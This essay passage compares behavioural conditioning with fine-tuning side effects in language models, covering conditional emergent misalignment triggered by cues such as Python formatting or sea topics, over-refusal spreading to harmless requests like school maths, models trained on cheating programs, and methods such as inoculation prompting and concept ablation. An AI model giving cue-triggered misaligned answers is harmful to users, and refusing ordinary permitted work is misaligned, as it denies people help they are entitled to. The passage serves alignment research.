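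The Belfast aversion was probably narrow because nausea attaches to flavours. A language model instead has whatever features helped it to predict text, and these may include what sort of person would write a given answer. This makes models more like the people who got shocks after the word "cow" and then reacted to other farm words. Similar training examples are therefore not enough reason for a developer to expect narrow suppression.

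### Do harmless comparisons narrow the effect?

They do, and sometimes a few are enough. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. The harmful recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the set. The models then gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but some to questions about fish or the sea. After training with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave these shares of misaligned answers:

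| General question | Misaligned | Sea version | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a quick buck | 0% | The same, in the maritime industry | 4.3% |
| Guests from history for a dinner party | 0% | The same, for a seafood dinner | 1.4% |
| Bored on a road trip | 0% | Bored on a fishing trip | 8.7% |

The safe recipes served much the same purpose as the safe periods in Honig's experiment with pigeons, since they showed that the danger was associated with fish and not with recipes in general. But the sets with more safe recipes also had fewer poisonous ones, which might account for part of the effect.

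A second experiment makes that explanation less likely. The researchers trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they asked it to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 25%. With only 20% insecure code, the rate for Python-formatted answers was 22.3%, so more than quadrupling the share of insecure code made little difference.

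Ordinary conversation worked here, although Xue and colleagues found that general instructions did little to prevent over-refusal. The results may differ because insecure code looks so unlike ordinary conversation that almost any chat shows the contrast. A request to break into a filing cabinet shares most of its wording with a request to open one, so showing that contrast may take more closely matched examples.

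### Does the effect last outside the training setting?

Birnbrauer's patient improved only where staff shocked him, and a model's trained behaviour can likewise depend on the setting in which it was trained. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) use the term conditionalisation for cases where a trained trait appears much more strongly when some pattern from the training is present than when it is absent. In some of their experiments, they put an irrelevant sentence, such as a fact about Venus, before every training example. Without that sentence, the model often showed less of what it had learned.

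The effect was not universal. In a model trained to answer in Spanish and in capitals, irrelevant sentences made both habits carry over better to new questions. Each data point also came from a single training run. Still, merely switching from one bland system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) to another reduced the measured emergent misalignment. A researcher who trains with one system prompt and tests with another may therefore conclude that a side effect is small when it is only tied to the first prompt.

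Training a model on good examples after bad ones doesn't necessarily remove the effect of the bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests but still give misaligned answers when the question contained cues from code. Similarly, conditioned fear can disappear in one box and return in another.

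### Do unmeasured effects go unreported?

Clinicians who punished self-injury mostly reported the side effects they had looked for. Researchers have likewise missed side effects of model training that they did not test for. In one of the original experiments on emergent misalignment, models were trained on data in which users asked for insecure code for educational purposes, and the researchers found no misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues later tested GPT-4.1 trained on the same data, using questions that included cues from the training prompts, and found a significant amount of misalignment.

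Asking the same questions more often doesn't solve this. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) collected ten answers to each of the 48 questions in one widely used test. If training had spoiled a model's answers on 2% of topics, and the 48 questions were a random sample of topics, the chance that none of them touched an affected topic would be 0.98⁴⁸, or about 38%. Collecting ten answers to each question would not lower that chance, but asking 200 different questions would lower it to about 2%.

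Tests of general ability do not cover everything a model might lose. Soligo and colleagues found that their training left Gemma's capabilities unaffected, but a model could solve problems as well as before and still be worse at writing an angry character for a play. Developers have an advantage over clinicians because they can keep a copy of the model from before training. If someone later thinks of something else the model might have lost, they can still compare the two versions, but nobody can go back and count how often Birnbrauer's patient used to sing.

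### Behaviour that piggybacks on shared features

The "piggyback" hypothesis, which dates from 2026, holds that a trained behaviour spreads to unrelated topics through features that the inputs share. For example, every harmful request in a refusal set might begin "Please give me step-by-step instructions". If the model learns to refuse in response to those opening words, it will also refuse a request for a cake recipe that begins the same way.

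Refusal could spread through similar topics or through shared opening words. If it spreads by topic, the model should refuse questions about locksmiths more often than questions about cakes, however they are worded. If it spreads through the opening words, removing them from questions about cakes should restore the model's help.

Several results already described fit the hypothesis, although none of those experiments was designed to test it. Asking for Python formatting produced misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming. One of Xue and colleagues' models began refusing school maths problems, which have little in common with burglary. Xue and colleagues also found that the harmless requests a model refused were closer to its refusal triggers, in its internal representations, than the ones it answered. This shows that internal similarity is correlated with refusal, but not that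 particular shared words caused it.

Kim and Kim found that a stock opening to the answers can make a model more sensitive to superficial cues, even when the opening contains no refusal. A developer might therefore need to vary how the answers begin as well as how the requests are worded.

### Inoculation prompting

Developers can use inoculation prompting to try to stop a model from learning unwanted behaviour from its training data. They add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the behaviour, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned to do both. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

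No example in that set separated Spanish from capitals, so harmless comparisons did not produce the effect. The researchers propose that the instruction made Spanish unsurprising, which left less pressure to change the model in general. This closely resembles blocking, with the instruction in place of the light that already predicts the shock. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with αβ = 0.3, a cue presented alone gains 0.30 on its first trial. If an instruction already accounts for 0.9 of the expected outcome, the same cue gains only 0.3 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.03.

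If this explanation is right, an instruction should protect the model better the more strongly it brings out the unwanted behaviour before training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between the two in four tests. Contrary to this pattern, some of their instructions worked well when the researchers trained the Qwen 2 model on programs that cheated, even though none had brought out any cheating in it before training.

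Wichers and colleagues also ran an experiment close to the problem of the tumbler. They trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using only reviews in which a mention of ambience went with a 3 or 4 and its absence with a lower score. The test reviews reversed this relation, so a model that relied on ambience would do badly. An instruction to give higher scores to reviews that mentioned ambience recovered most of the lost accuracy, while instructions about food or shoe size did much worse.

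The sweet given to children before chemotherapy is the closest clinical parallel, because it drew aversion away from their dinner and did not have to be served again. In the alcohol clinic, Boland's explanations alone did not stop his patients from developing aversions.

Inoculation has reduced emergent misalignment substantially. *Inoculation Adapters* cites reductions of 75% to 90% in one company's reinforcement learning. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a fall from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion weights each, and the instructions worked better than placebo prompts. But the method has side effects of its own:

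- It can suppress wanted behaviour. Riché and Warncke found that a single fixed instruction often weakened the habit they wanted to keep. Thousands of rephrasings helped to restore that habit, but usually brought back some of the unwanted one.
- It can leave the unwanted behaviour available to other prompts. Riché and colleagues found that even an instruction not to be evil could bring out misaligned answers in a model inoculated with an instruction to be evil.
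- It may remove a bad answer without supplying a good one. According to *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, models trained this way rarely corrected a user's false claim.

### Concept ablation

Developers can also prevent a model from using a concept while it trains. Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed this in 2025 as concept ablation fine-tuning. They represent the unwanted concept by one or more directions in the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers. For a single direction u of length 1, they replace each activity h with

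h − (h·u)u

Suppose the activity is (5, 5) and the unwanted direction is (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 7, so the method subtracts (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component in the unwanted direction. The method removes that component both when the model computes an answer and when training calculates the weight changes, so the model has to fit the examples some other way.

Riché and colleagues compared this method with others in nine experiments, each with one trait to keep and one to avoid. On average, inoculation prompting balanced the two better than concept ablation did. Concept ablation did slightly better than prompting in three experiments where instructions could not bring out the unwanted trait. The uncertainty was large, so the ranking could change with other traits.

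An inoculation adapter is a small set of extra weights trained to produce the unwanted trait. Researchers attach it while the model learns its task, then remove it. In one experiment, a model trained only on French written in a cipher learned to write French without reliably learning the cipher. The adapters left far fewer ways to bring back the unwanted trait than prompting did. But across the methods, stronger suppression of the unwanted trait usually meant losing more of the wanted one.

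Conditioning has no real counterpart to concept ablation. A clinician can keep a cue out of the session, as Boland did by treating patients before breakfast, and could keep a patient from learning about a smell by pegging his nose. But nobody can remove the idea of alcohol from a person for an hour and then put it back. The brain lesions in rats were permanent, and they damaged a kind of learning rather than a single idea.

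### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could test the positions by training a small model to stop helping with burglary while varying how often a harmless feature, such as a bakery, appears in the requests. In separate runs, 50%, 80% or 100% of the burglary requests would concern a bakery, and the rest some other building. Half of the runs would include harmless questions about bakeries with helpful answers, and the other half would include the same number of harmless questions about other subjects, to keep the amount of training equal. Researchers would penalise the harmful answer in half of the runs and reward an alternative in the other half. Combining these three factors gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 conditions.

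Given Kim and Kim's results, an alternative reply that names the crime and suggests something lawful would be a fairer comparison with the penalty than a stock apology alone. Each condition would need several runs, because Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment on some questions peaked at an intermediate share of bad data.

Before and after training, the researchers would measure the probability of a helpful answer to harmless questions about bakeries alone. They would do the same for florists, which never appeared in training, and check that the model no longer helped with burglary at other buildings. Repeating the tests with a different system prompt would show whether any loss of helpfulness depended on the training setting. Counting refusals would not be enough, because a penalty might lead the model to give useless answers that aren't refusals.

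The Rescorla-Wagner rule gives definite predictions. Suppose burglary and bakery are equally noticeable, with αβ = 0.3 for each, and both start at zero. In the last column, a harmless bakery question follows each burglary request. The bakery's average strength would then be:

| Burglary requests that mention a bakery | After 10 requests | After very long training | After 10 requests, with harmless bakery questions |
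|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 80% | 0.37 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

At 50% and 80%, training eventually attributes the penalty entirely to burglary, because burglary is penalised even when no bakery is involved. At 100%, every burglary request involves a bakery, so these requests alone can never show which of the two brings the penalty.

If the clinical cases carry over, models should show this order under both the penalty and the reward. Longer training should restore help with bakeries at 50% and 80% but not at 100%, and the harmless questions should reduce the loss in every row. The exact numbers matter less, since nobody knows how noticeable a bakery is to a model.

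If the cases do not carry over, the table should predict no better than chance, or the order should change from one model to another. A forecast based on the model's internals, such as the overlap that Chen and colleagues measured between training steps, should then do better. For example, a model that represents bakeries and burglary very differently might keep answering bakery questions even at 100%. The penalty and the reward might also produce quite different losses, because a penalty does not determine which answers will replace the penalised one.

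Someone who uses the cases only as a source of hypotheses expects mixed results. For example, harmless comparisons might help everywhere, while the percentages might have an effect only when refusals were rewarded. Almost any result would fit this position, so it would gain real support only if the same mixture recurred in several models and no one could have predicted it from the clinical record.

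Even if the table's predictions held for a model, they might not hold for patients. The Rescorla-Wagner rule is a simple case of gradient descent on an error, so a model might follow it even if patients never did. Researchers would therefore also need to test people, perhaps using loss of points, as O'Donnell did with lines of different lengths. Participants could lose points for choosing pictures with a certain shape, which would appear with a harmless colour 50%, 80% or 100% of the time. They would then choose among pictures with the colour alone.
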